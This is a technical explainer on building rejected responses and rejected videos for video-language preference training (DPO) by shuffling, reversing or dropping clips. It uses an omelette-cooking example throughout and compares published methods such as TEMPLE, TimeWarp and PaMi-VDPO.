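# Building rejected responses for video-language preference training by perturbing time

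## What rejected responses are and why video models get time wrong

A video-language model takes sampled video frames and text as input and answers in text. These models often name the right events in a video but get their order, direction, length or number wrong. One remedy is preference training on altered video. A developer shuffles, reverses, drops or swaps parts of a video, uses the result to make a bad example, and trains the model to favour the answer that fits the intact video. When the bad example is text, it is called a rejected response.

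The running example is a short video in which a cook cracks an egg (A), whisks it (B), pours it into a pan (C) and folds the omelette (D). A model that describes the video as A, C, B, D has identified all four events but swapped the order of B and C.

### How a video reaches the model

Software first picks a limited number of still frames from the video. An image encoder turns each frame into a grid of vectors, and a small connector network maps these into the space the language model uses to represent words. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a block of T × H × W tokens, where T is the number of time steps and H and W are the grid's height and width. The model flattens this block into one long row and places it between the instruction and the user's question.

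Frame sampling limits the information a model gets about time, and sampling methods vary widely. The tests in *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, used two frames a second, up to 2,048 frames, for Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. InternVL3.5 got 32 frames spread evenly over each video, regardless of length. GPT-5 got one frame a second, each with a written time label, and for videos longer than 80 seconds the testers tiled every four consecutive frames into a single image. MOSS-VL adapts its rate to the amount of motion, from 1 to 16 frames a second, though the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives one or two as typical.

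Suppose the omelette video lasts 64 seconds and cracking the egg takes three of them. Sampling two frames a second gives six frames of the cracking, while sampling 32 frames from the whole video gives one or two. Shi and colleagues used eight frames in their experiments, which would put the frames eight seconds apart, so the cracking (event A) would more often than not fall between two of them. Qwen2.5-VL also merges frames in pairs, so eight frames become four time steps.

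Information about order then reaches the model through three channels, as Rahman (2026) calls them in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*: the pictures themselves, written timestamps, and position indices, which are numbers the attention mechanism uses to tell tokens' positions apart. Timestamps are ordinary text, such as the "3.0 seconds" that Qwen3-VL puts before a time step. Its predecessor instead tied the position indices to clock time. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this produced very large, sparse indices in long videos and required costly training data at many frame rates.

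Models differ in which of these routes they rely on, so each model has to be tested. When Shi and colleagues reversed the frames fed to Qwen2.5-VL but kept each frame's original index, the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions fell by 15.45%. Reversing only the indices lowered it by less than 2%. They concluded that order arises from causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the sequence of frames affects the computation regardless of their indices.

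Rahman applied the same intervention to Molmo2, a model whose visual tokens attend in both directions, and found the opposite. When reversed frames had forward indices, Molmo2 described the forward events, which it had never been shown. When the indices matched the reversed frames, it mostly described the backward events correctly. Qwen3-VL's answers matched the order of the frames in both cases. Anyone who shuffles a video therefore has to decide whether each frame keeps its original timestamp and index. If the frames keep their timestamps, the times appear out of order, and a model could detect the shuffling from the text alone.

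### What temporal hallucination covers

The survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) defines video hallucination as fluent, plausible output that contradicts what the video observably contains. It distinguishes two types by whether the video holds visual evidence for the claim. In dynamic distortion, the evidence is present but the model misrepresents how it unfolds. In content fabrication, there is no clear visual evidence, and the claim comes from patterns the model learned in training or from the soundtrack.

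Dynamic distortion has two branches. The first, which the survey calls spatiotemporal dynamics, covers errors of order (the cook pours the egg and then whisks it), including reversed motion; errors of duration (a long whisking becomes "a quick stir"); and errors of frequency (one egg becomes two). In this report, "temporal hallucination" refers to this branch and means a statement about order, direction, duration or count that the video contradicts. The second branch, referential inconsistency, covers errors that merge people or scenes from different parts of a video, such as describing two cooks as one.

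Fabrications and distortions can produce similar sentences. If the video never shows the cook salting the egg, but the model reports it because cooks usually do so, the model has fabricated an event. If the video does show the cook adding salt, but the model reports it at the wrong moment, the error is a distortion. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs "the person is standing up". This is a distortion if the video shows the person sitting down, and a fabrication if it shows no such movement.

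Video models' captions can be unreliable even about which events occur. *TEMPLE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared captions by Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from 2024, with events marked by hand in the keyframes of 19 videos. Precision was 74.4% and recall 35.0%, so about a quarter of the events in the captions had no counterpart in the annotations, and the captions missed nearly two thirds of the annotated events. The sample is small, the model is old, and the comparison concerns the presence of events more than their order. Still, a model that leaves out events is unlikely to order them correctly.

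### Why the errors arise

The architecture is part of the cause. Huang and colleagues point to encoders built for still images and to connectors that pool frames together, both of which tend to discard motion before it reaches the language model. Li and colleagues put more weight on training. Videos in public datasets often match their text only loosely, and many questions about them can be answered from a single frame. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT, which trains a model to reproduce given answers) both train the model to predict the next word, and that objective gives no special weight to time. A model can predict most of the words in a caption of the omelette video from one picture of a pan and some knowledge of cooking. It can also guess the order of events, since the egg has to be cracked before the omelette can be folded.

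Rahman's reversed clips show the effect of such guesses. TempCompass, a benchmark of short videos, includes 95 clips that run backwards, and Rahman gave them to seven models as ordinary input. For six of the models, 59% to 75% of the errors were the answer that would have been right for the forward clip, compared with about 37% if errors had been random. Models said a building was "being constructed" when they were shown a reversed construction time-lapse in which it comes down.

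Some video models also give the most attention to a particular position in the video, whatever the frame there shows. In *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention the text tokens give each sampled frame. They found that the same position dominates across videos, an early frame in Video-LLaVA and a late one in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. It stayed dominant even when they replaced the frame with a black image. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 favoured the beginning and end of the sequence. Hiding the dominant frame from most decoder layers of LLaVA-NeXT-Video raised its accuracy on a hallucination benchmark from 27.12% to 29.29%, while hiding a random frame lowered it to 26.61%. The gain is small, and attention is an imperfect measure of what a model uses, but the black-frame result suggests that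 attention in Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video depends on a frame's position as well as its content. In the omelette example, a model that relies on a late frame gets most of its evidence from the folding.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a training item with a chosen and a rejected member, which differ either in the response or in the video. In the more common kind, the video and question are the same and only the responses differ. For the omelette video, the chosen response could be "the cook cracks an egg, whisks it, pours it into a pan and folds the omelette", and the rejected response could be the same sentence with whisking and pouring swapped.

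The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for text. With a video added to the input, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid V,x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid V,x)
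$$

Here $V$ is the video, $x$ the question or instruction, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid V,x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken at the start of training. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive when the model assigns $y$ a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when it assigns a lower one. The logarithm is natural, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its reference.

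The formula comes from an older method in which developers first fit a reward model to human preferences, then train the language model to earn high reward while keeping it close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under that method implies a reward of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the input. Both responses share the same input, so this term cancels in the difference between their rewards, and developers don't need a separate reward model.

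At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, or about 0.69. Later, the chosen response might have a log-ratio of +3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected response a log-ratio of −5, which makes it about 150 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 0.1 × (3 − (−5)) = 0.8, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.37. The pair also affects the parameters less, because DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.31. This weighting concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

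The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. These two effects cancel up to the first word where the responses differ. In the omelette pair, "the cook cracks an egg" therefore contributes no training signal, which begins where one response continues with whisking and the other with pouring. In SFT on the chosen response, much of the training signal would come from the shared words.

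That concentration makes the method attractive for temporal errors. However, the model can ignore $V$, even though $V$ enters both log-ratios. The model can widen the margin on the omelette pair by learning that whisking comes before pouring in recipes, and it would then give the same answer for a video in which the cook pours first and stirs the egg in the pan. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it lets the model lower the loss without the ability the task was meant to require. Disturbed videos may prevent such shortcuts or introduce new ones, depending on how the pairs are made.

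### Where the idea came from

In an early use of DPO on video, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-Hound with a text-only language model as the judge. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, described this as the first successful use of DPO in this domain. The fine-tuned model answered each of 20,000 questions six times, and ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5 using a reference answer and a detailed caption of the video. For each question, they took one answer with a score of 3 or more as the chosen response and one below 3 as the rejected response. They dropped questions whose six answers all fell on the same side of that threshold. About 17,000 pairs remained, and the scoring cost less than $20. Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks rose from 62.65% to 70.75%, although another version of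 ChatGPT graded those benchmarks too.

The judge in this scheme, ChatGPT, had no access to the video and relied on captions that GPT-4V had written from ten frames each. It could mark down an answer for getting the order of events wrong only if the caption recorded that order. When GPT-4V judged from the frames instead, it agreed with ChatGPT on the better of two answers in somewhat over 70% of cases. The rejected responses also contained whatever mistakes the model happened to make, which could be about objects or colours as easily as about time, so a developer who wants a particular kind of error has to induce it deliberately.

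*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do that for still images, called POVID. It uses existing correct answers as the chosen responses and pairs each with two rejected ones. GPT-4V makes one by editing plausible errors into the correct answer, and the model itself produces the other from a picture blurred with noise. The noise weakens the visual evidence, so the model relies more on which things usually appear together. After "a knife and", for example, it ranked "fork" above "plate", although the picture showed a plate. With too much noise, the model began to write about pixels instead. To keep the noise-triggered answer close to the correct one, POVID has the model predict each word from the noised picture and the preceding words of the correct answer. Unlike standard DPO, its loss compares each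 correct answer with two separately weighted rejected answers. It also scores the noise-triggered answer with the noised picture as input, whereas standard DPO would score both answers in a pair with the clean one.

For video, a developer can disturb time instead of adding noise, and can use the disturbed video to build a preference pair in two ways. The first is to obtain a text from the disturbed video, as Li and colleagues did when they adapted POVID's idea to video, and use it as the rejected response while the model trains on the intact video. The second is to keep the original response and use the disturbed video as a rejected video, so that the model learns to find the response less likely when it receives that video. With the first method, the disturbance reaches the model only through the wording of the rejected text. With the second, the model receives the disturbed video itself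 and can learn to recognise an abrupt cut or a timestamp out of sequence.

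## Choosing videos and questions whose answers depend on order

Shuffling a video produces a useful rejected example only if it changes the correct answer. Most video data doesn't meet this condition. Many clips change little from start to end. For example, a shuffled recording of someone talking at a desk looks much like the original. Many questions can also be answered from a single frame, such as who is present or what they are holding.

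### How much one frame gives away

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TIME*, measured the problem on four benchmarks meant to test temporal understanding, three existing ones and their own TIMEBench. They tested VideoLLaMA 2, a 2024 model, with a single random frame from each video and then with only black images. The table compares these accuracies (in %) with random guessing and with the model's score on the full video.

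| Benchmark | Guessing | Black images | One frame | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 27.3 | 32.2 | 38.8 | 45.9 |
| TempCompass | 30.0 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| AutoEval-Video | 0.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| TIMEBench | 28.3 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 27.4 |

On the three older benchmarks, a single frame gives roughly three fifths of the full video's improvement over guessing. A single frame seems to help much less on TIMEBench because Wang and colleagues tested three other models on each question with one random frame, and removed the question if at least two answered correctly.

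VideoLLaMA 2's low single-frame score on TIMEBench can't show that the questions need the other frames, because the model scored no better than chance even with the full video. The filter removes some good questions because judges can guess the answer. If the three judges guessed independently, at least two would pick the right option on about 16% of four-option questions. That loss is tolerable in a training set because a developer can usually find more questions.

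A question can also require several frames without requiring them in order. Rahman tested this on TempCompass by comparing the full video with a single frame and then with shuffled frames. Shuffling lowered the scores of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL by 37 points on questions about changing attributes (such as a background that turns from pink to blue), 30 to 33 points on order, 12 to 14 on direction, at most 5 on speed, and about 1 on naming an action. On speed questions, scores were 11 points higher with the full video than with one frame, so a model needs several frames to judge speed but can apparently do it with the frames out of sequence.

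General benchmarks show similar results. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same on shuffled frames, and occasionally better. Much of a long video can also be unnecessary for answering the questions. *Video-Index* (2026) found that on Video-MME, a widely used general benchmark, 32 frames from a randomly placed tenth of each video preserved 75% of the accuracy achieved with 32 frames from the whole video. On Video-MMMU the figure was 42%, so the amount of unnecessary video varies widely between datasets.

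### TEMPLE's filter for videos

Li and colleagues built their TEMPLE training set from 47,112 YouTube videos of one to three minutes in the public dataset LLaVA-Video-178K. They filtered for videos with several distinct events and clear boundaries between them, and fewer than 5% passed.

Li and colleagues first split each video into scenes with TransNetV2, a neural network that finds cuts and gradual transitions. They discarded single-colour scenes shorter than 0.2 seconds, which are usually transitions, and rejected any video that contained a scene longer than 16 seconds. Long shots often hold several events with no cut between them, which the available tools can't reliably separate. This left 10,915 videos. Since one long shot is enough to reject a video, the rule removed a much larger share of the longer ones. It kept 39% of the one-to-two-minute videos but only 9% of the two-to-three-minute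 ones.

Li and colleagues next removed videos that cut often but show little new, such as interviews that alternate between two faces. They used SigLIP, an image encoder, to turn the middle frame of each scene into a vector, and grouped scenes whose vectors were similar enough. They kept videos with 4 to 32 groups, because those with fewer had too little visual information and those with more took too much computation to process and were too hard for the model. This left 2,195 videos. From each remaining scene they took two sharp frames, near one third and two thirds of its length, to use when generating captions.

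The omelette video could easily fail this filter. If the cook whisks for 20 seconds in one shot, the 16-second rule rejects the video. If the camera never leaves the counter, the four events may fall into only one or two groups because the frames look alike. The filter uses visual variety as a proxy for dependence on order, so it favours edited footage that moves between settings. A model trained on such videos gets few examples of order within a continuous shot, where most of the omelette's events take place.

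That bias may be useful. In a travel montage, the beach could come before or after the market, so a model can't predict the order from general knowledge the way it can with the omelette. TEMPLE's filter does not distinguish between these two kinds of video. Li and colleagues' ablations cover the training order and the difficulty schedule but not the filter, so the filter's contribution to their results is unknown.

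### Annotated scenes and temporal questions

A developer can avoid most of this work by starting from videos that already have scene annotations. Vani, Jena and colleagues (2025) did this for TimeWarp, the method in *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs*. They used FineVideo, which has more than 43,000 videos averaging about five minutes, with timestamps and a description for each scene. They trimmed each video to at most 105 seconds and required at least two scenes. The resulting videos average three clips of 21 seconds, so a typical TimeWarp clip is longer than any scene TEMPLE allows.

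Requiring only two scenes is a weak filter, because two scenes permit only one wrong order and the rule doesn't require them to look different. But the annotations provide a written record of what happens when, which TEMPLE has to get from the model's own captions.

The two methods also differ in the task. Li and colleagues used only detailed captioning, because they considered the annotations in video question-answering datasets unreliable. Detailed captions also help because a caption that recounts every event in sequence is wrong for almost any other sequence, so nearly every shuffle produces a real contrast. A vague caption lacks this advantage, since "a cook makes an omelette" fits the clips in any order.

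Vani and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the scene descriptions in order and asked it for three questions with answers, using words such as "before", "after", "beginning" and "end". Each question focuses the training signal on one fact about time instead of spreading it over a paragraph. However, each question depends on order in its own way, and the pipeline they describe has no step to check that the answer changes when the scenes change order.

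Temporal wording in a question does not guarantee that the answer depends on order. For example, one question in their data is what a person does "at the beginning of the video before discussing her skincare routine". In the preferred answer she smiles and waves, and in the rejected answer she smiles and looks down. The answers differ in the gesture but not in when it happens, so a model could learn to prefer the first without learning anything about the order of events.

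Vani and colleagues tested how hard their data was by giving six models an original video, its shuffled version and the two answers, and asking them to match the answers to the videos. The models got the whole set right at most 3.2% of the time, against 12.5% for the random baseline. Vani and colleagues took this as a sign of quality because they expected good temporal data to be difficult. But pairs with two equally correct answers would be just as difficult, so the low scores could also come from defective questions.

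### False rejection

A false rejection is a pair whose rejected member is as correct as the chosen one because the perturbation did not change the answer. *PaMi-VDPO* (2025) introduced the term "false-rejected" for perturbed videos, and the same problem affects rejected text.

Suppose a developer plays the four omelette clips in reverse order. The answer to "what happens first?" changes from cracking the egg to folding the omelette, so this question gives a valid pair. The answer to "what colour is the pan?" is still "black". If the rejected member is text, the model may produce "black" for both videos, and the pair provides no training signal because the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel. The model may also produce "the pan is black" for one video and "it is a black pan" for the other, and training then rewards a difference in phrasing. If the rejected member is the video, the harm is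 more direct, because the loss trains the model to assign a lower probability to "black" for a video that plainly shows a black pan.

A random shuffle can produce false rejections even when the question is about order. Four events have 23 wrong orders, and cracking the egg still comes first in five of them. In 11 of the 23, the correct answer to "does the cook whisk the egg before pouring it?" is still "yes", so a developer who shuffles at random and skips the check would get a false rejection for that question almost half the time. Reversing the clips avoids this for both questions, but it leaves the middle scene of a three-scene video in place.

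### Clean questions against mixed ones

*PaMi-VDPO* includes a controlled test of how much false rejections matter. From 10,000 question-answer examples in TemporalBench and LLaVA-Video-178K, GPT-4o selected 3,000 "clean" examples with questions about direction, speed, sequence and the like. For comparison, 3,000 "mixed" examples were drawn at random from the same 10,000. The paper then trains LLaVA-OneVision-7B on each set separately, with the shuffled video as the rejected input, and compares both results with the untrained baseline.

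| Training questions | Change on hallucination tests | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| 3,000 mixed | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The hallucination score comes from five parts of the benchmark VideoHallucer, and the general score averages TempCompass, NExT-QA and Video-MME. It is not entirely clear from the chart which model the 0.8 and the 0.6 belong to, but the clean questions score higher on both measures either way. Training loss was also steadier with the clean questions, although the paper shows this only in words and a curve. Shuffling with all 10,000 unfiltered examples changed the hallucination score by +1.2 and the general score by −0.4, so the 3,000 selected questions reduced hallucination about as much without lowering the general score.

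The result supports filtering, but the differences are around one point on one model. Besides causing fewer false rejections, the clean questions give the model more practice with time, which TempCompass, one of the three "general" benchmarks, tests directly. Training on each set without shuffled videos would have shown how much of the gain came from the questions. If Rahman's results carry over, the clean set was not fully clean, because it included questions about speed, which shuffling barely affects. Selecting questions with GPT-4o is also expensive at scale, and *PaMi-VDPO* replaces it with an automatic weighting of several perturbed videos.

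### A check for each item

Sorting questions by topic is only an approximation, because whether an answer changes depends on both the question and the perturbation. A stricter check is to ask the question about both the intact and the perturbed video and keep the item only if the correct answer changes. This check gives the following results for the omelette example when each clip still plays forwards.

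| Question | Intact (A, B, C, D) | Reversed (D, C, B, A) | Shuffled (A, C, B, D) | Keep with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens first? | Cracking | Folding | Cracking | Reversal only |
| What comes right after whisking? | Pouring | Cracking | Folding | Both |
| Is the egg whisked before it is poured? | Yes | No | No | Both |
| What colour is the pan? | Black | Black | Black | Neither |

The check has to use the correct answer, because a model's answer may stay the same when the correct one changes, or change when the correct one doesn't. *What Happens When* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision still did well on shuffled videos at both 7 and 72 billion parameters, and attributes this to models inferring the usual course of events from isolated frames. Such a model would answer "yes" to the whisking question about the omelette whatever the order, so a check based on its answers would throw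 away a good item.

The model may also change its answer when the correct answer has not changed. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling individual frames cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0%, even though the number of times something happened in the original recording was the same. Scattered frames make repeated events hard to tell apart, so a changed count may reflect confusion more than a new correct answer.

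Existing filters still mostly rely on model answers. *TOC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for following objects through a video, drops a question if a model gets it right with both ordered and shuffled frames. It keeps questions the model gets wrong both times, on the grounds that they are hard and show no sign of a shortcut. That is reasonable for a test, but in preference training those questions could contain undetected false rejections.

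Scene annotations let the developer find the correct answer without relying on a model to interpret the video. The developer writes the events as a timed list, applies the perturbation to the list, and answers the question from both the original and perturbed versions. A text-only language model can produce the answers, and a person can check a sample. The developer should compare the answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same answer count as no change. If the perturbation removes a clip, the developer also has to confirm that the question still makes sense. For example, a question about what happens "right after whisking" no longer works if the whisking has been removed. The method depends on the quality of the list, and Vani and colleagues acknowledge that FineVideo's short scene descriptions may miss how one event leads into another.

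An item can pass this check and still be easy to guess from general knowledge, like the whisking question, so it also needs a text-only test. *TempCore* (2025) scored the questions in six benchmarks on how much they depend on the video and how sensitive they are to which frames a model receives. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so a filter for one will not catch failures of the other. *TimeSearch-R* (2025) applies a related filter to training data, removing questions that a model can answer from limited visual input.

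For some questions, a developer can make guessing fail instead of discarding the item. A model asked which way a child is moving may answer with the direction the child faces, which works unless the video is played backwards. Wang and colleagues therefore added reversed copies of such videos to their fine-tuning data. The child faces the same way in both versions but moves in opposite directions, so the model can get both right only by following the movement.

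## Choosing how to disturb time, and how strongly

A disturbance makes only some statements about a video false, so a developer has to choose one that matches the errors the training should correct. Reversing the omelette clips, for example, does not help correct errors about how long the whisking takes.

### What each operation changes

The table applies the common operations to the omelette video (A cracking, B whisking, C pouring, D folding).

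| Operation | Result | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping clips | A, D | Which events appear, and how many | Order and motion in the remaining clips |
| Shuffling all frames | Frames of A to D mixed together | Order, motion and continuity | The set of pictures |
| Shuffling frames within chunks | A, B, C, D, each scrambled | Motion inside each chunk | Order of the chunks |
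| Shuffling chunks or clips | A, C, B, D | Order of events | Motion inside each chunk or clip |
| Reversing clips | D, C, B, A, each forwards | Order of every pair of events | Motion inside each clip |
| Reversing frames | D, C, B, A, each backwards | Order of events and direction of motion | Durations, and which frames are neighbours |
| Changing the frame rate | A, B, C, D, faster or slower | Apparent speed and duration | Order and direction |
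| Using another clip from the same long video | The same cook slices bread | The events | Usually the people, place and style |
| Using a clip from another video | A football match | Nearly everything | Little or nothing |

In *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, Sarkar and Etemad (2025) divide the sampled frames into short chunks. Their "local" shuffling reorders the frames within each chunk, while their "global" shuffling reorders the chunks but keeps the frames within each one in order. Unless the chunks line up with scene boundaries, one may contain the end of the whisking and the start of the pouring, and local shuffling then mixes the two events.

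Dropping clips can remove events, but it keeps the remaining ones in order. It therefore can't falsify "the cook whisks the egg before pouring it", though it can remove one of the two events and make a question about their order unanswerable. Li and colleagues drop clips because a caption written from part of a video omits details or guesses at them, and they want training to penalise both faults. Blacking out frames also removes evidence but keeps the timing. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) blacked out half the frames and left the video's length and frame rate unchanged.

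Reversing the order of the clips produces the same order of events as reversing the frames, but different motion. The egg still falls from the bowl into the pan when the clips are reversed, but reversing the frames makes it rise from the pan into the bowl, which also changes the answers to questions about direction. Li and colleagues always reverse clips, because they reorder written captions of the clips and leave the frames unchanged. Frame reversal can fail if the developer wants to use the model's description of the altered video as the rejected response. The models Rahman tested often described reversed footage as if it ran forwards, and such a description would match the chosen response.

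Changing the speed has an effect only if the model can detect the change. A model that gets 32 evenly spaced frames from any video, without timestamps, receives almost the same frames from the omelette video at normal and double speed, so the developer has no contrast to train on.

The choice of perturbation also depends on how the model processes frames. Qwen2.5-VL merges frames in pairs, so shuffling single frames before they reach the encoder can blend a picture of the whisk with one of the folded omelette. Shuffling whole pairs avoids this. Rearranging only the position indices would have little effect on that model, given Shi and colleagues' findings.

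Temporal changes can also make a model's output more repetitive. *VideoSTF* (2026) added, deleted or replaced one or two frames, reversed the frames, or shuffled them. Depending on the number of frames, these changes raised the rate of repetitive output by 78% to 205% for LLaVA-Video-7B and by 67% to 108% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A rejected response generated from a disturbed video may therefore be more repetitive than the chosen one, a difference unrelated to the order of events.

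### How often a shuffle makes the answer wrong

A uniform shuffle, in which every order of the clips is equally likely, leaves any two events in their true order half the time. Swapping the whisking and pouring clips pairs each order in which whisking comes first with exactly one in which pouring comes first, so the two kinds are equally common, whatever the number of clips. A shuffle therefore reverses the answers to only half of the questions, on average, that ask which of two events came first.

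Ruling out the original order helps only when there are few clips. With two clips, the only wrong order changes the answer. With three, two of the five wrong orders still keep the two events in the correct order, and with four, 11 of the 23 do, as counted earlier. The share approaches one half as the number of clips grows. A shuffle is more likely to falsify a statement about more events, since a random order keeps three events in sequence one time in six and four events one time in 24.

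*Beyond Entropy* (2026), a method for training video models to reason, uses a stricter shuffle called a derangement, in which every keyframe moves to a different position. Four clips have nine derangements. All nine change the answer to "what happens first?", but whisking still comes before pouring in four of them. Clip reversal flips every pair, so it is safer for two-event questions. However, it offers less variety, since each video has only one reversed version, while a video of 12 clips has about 479 million wrong orders. A developer who knows which two events a question is about can get both advantages by reshuffling until their order is reversed.

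These proportions apply when each event stays in one piece. If the developer shuffles single frames, events break up and mix. Suppose the model gets two frames of whisking and two of pouring. Both whisking frames come first in one sixth of shuffles, both pouring frames come first in another sixth, and the frames interleave in the remaining two thirds, where neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly right. Frame shuffling therefore mostly removes the evidence for an answer instead of giving evidence for a different one, as clip shuffling does.

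### Setting the strength

Li and colleagues control the size of the disturbance with a factor *r*. For a video of *N* clips, dropping keeps *N*/*r* of them, rounded up. For shuffling and reversal, they divide the clips into that same number of groups and move each group as a block. They say a larger *r* disturbs the video more strongly and makes the pair easier, because the disturbed video differs more obviously from the intact one.

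The next table shows this for a video of 12 clips and the four values they used. Twelve clips form 66 pairs, and the last two columns show how many of those pairs are in the wrong order, assuming groups of equal size.

| *r* | Clips kept, or groups | Possible orders of the groups | Pairs flipped by a shuffle, on average | Pairs flipped by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 720 | 30 | 60 |
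| 4 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping gets stronger as *r* rises, as described, leaving six of the 12 clips at *r* = 2 and one at *r* = 16. Shuffling and reversal get weaker, because fewer pairs change places. At *r* = 16, all 12 clips form one group, so their order doesn't change, and the same is true of any video with 16 clips or fewer. The version of the paper prepared for the AAAI 2026 conference has the same formula.

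The contradiction would disappear if ⌈*N*/*r*⌉ were the number of clips in each group instead of the number of groups. Twelve clips would then form 2, 4, 6 and 12 groups as *r* rises. Shuffling the groups would reverse the order of 18, 27, 30 and 33 pairs of clips on average, so the disturbance would grow with *r*, as Li and colleagues say it should. The size of their dataset slightly supports this reading. They report 6,385 preference pairs at every level, which suggests that they didn't have to discard short videos at *r* = 16, although they may have kept pairs in which nothing had moved. Anyone who reuses the scheme should check their published code instead of relying on the formula.

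To compare easy pairs with hard ones, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B separately on the pairs from each level. They tested the resulting models on Vinoground, which uses videos whose captions contain the same words in a different order. The models trained on easier pairs scored higher. They attribute this to the model's weak temporal understanding at the start of training, which makes subtle differences hard to learn from. They therefore trained in stages, from easy pairs to hard ones.

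The uncertainty about *r* also affects this result. If the code follows the printed formula, the easiest level contains little real reordering for shorter videos, and its useful pairs come mostly from dropping all but one or two clips. The comparison would then show that pairs made by removing events are more useful for training than pairs made by reordering them, which differs from Li and colleagues' conclusion. The comparison also used only one model and one benchmark.

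Other developers set the strength by how much material they alter. Each training run in *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) uses a single operation, which shuffles a fixed number of frames, blanks a fixed number of frames, or masks a fixed area of every frame. The stated aim is to disrupt the detailed evidence while keeping the video close to what the encoder normally receives.

### Another clip or the same clip reversed

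The first of two direct comparisons of perturbations is in *PaMi-VDPO*. The researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the 10,000 examples from which they had drawn their clean and mixed questions, using seven ways of making the rejected video: cropping, a clip from another video, a different clip from the same long video, shuffling, reversal, a changed frame rate, and a combination of two of these.

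The clip from the same long video reduced hallucination most, raising the score on five parts of VideoHallucer by 3.5 points. Reversal raised it by 1.0, and all seven options raised it by at least 0.2. All seven also lowered the average on three general benchmarks, and the same-video clip lowered it most, by 1.1 points.

This result compares a visual change with a temporal one, rather than two ways of teaching time. Swapping in a clip of the same cook slicing bread contradicts almost everything a response says about the omelette, including statements unrelated to order, and *PaMi-VDPO* itself classes this swap as a visual change. Reversal contradicts only statements about order or direction. Because the training questions were a mixture, many of the reversed videos still fit the response and were false rejections. VideoHallucer also favours visual changes, because only one of its five parts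 concerns time.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The full method gives the model two rejected videos for each question and puts more weight on the one that changes the model's output more, which reduces the influence of false rejections. The researchers compared three ways to choose the two videos.

| Rejected videos | Change on hallucination tests | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
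| Temporal only (shuffling, reversal, frame rate) | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| Visual only (cropping, same-video clip) | +3.9 | +0.7 |
| Both kinds | +5.3 | +1.2 |

With this weighting, temporal changes come within half a point of visual ones on hallucination and slightly exceed them on the general tests. Using both kinds together works better on hallucination than using either alone, presumably because some questions depend on order and others on content. The choice of temporal change matters much less. Combined with a same-video clip, shuffling averaged 58.4 over all the benchmarks, changing the frame rate 58.1 and reversal 57.9, against 54.3 for the untrained baseline. Combined with cropping, changing the frame rate scored highest at 58.2, again half a point above reversal.

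*PaMi-VDPO* also seems to contradict the finding that easier pairs work better. It divides disturbances into those that keep the video recognisable and those that don't, such as substituting a clip from another video. Hallucination scores improved by 5.3 points when both rejected videos were recognisable, but by only 0.2 when neither was. The researchers report that the loss fell too quickly with unrecognisable videos because the model could reject them without looking closely. Both results could hold if the two papers' easy pairs differ in difficulty. Even the strongest disturbance in TEMPLE uses material from the same video, so its easy pairs may be no easier than the recognisable ones in *PaMi-VDPO*. The methods also reject different things, text in TEMPLE and video in *PaMi-VDPO*.

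### Shuffling with and without masks

Sarkar and Etemad ran the second comparison. In their method, the rejected member of each pair is text. They give the model a disturbed video and a question, and if its answer is wrong, they pair it with the correct one. They normally combine shuffling with masks that cover 25% to 50% of every frame. To separate the effects of shuffling and masking, they trained VideoChat2, an older 7-billion-parameter model that takes 16 frames, on answers generated from six kinds of input.

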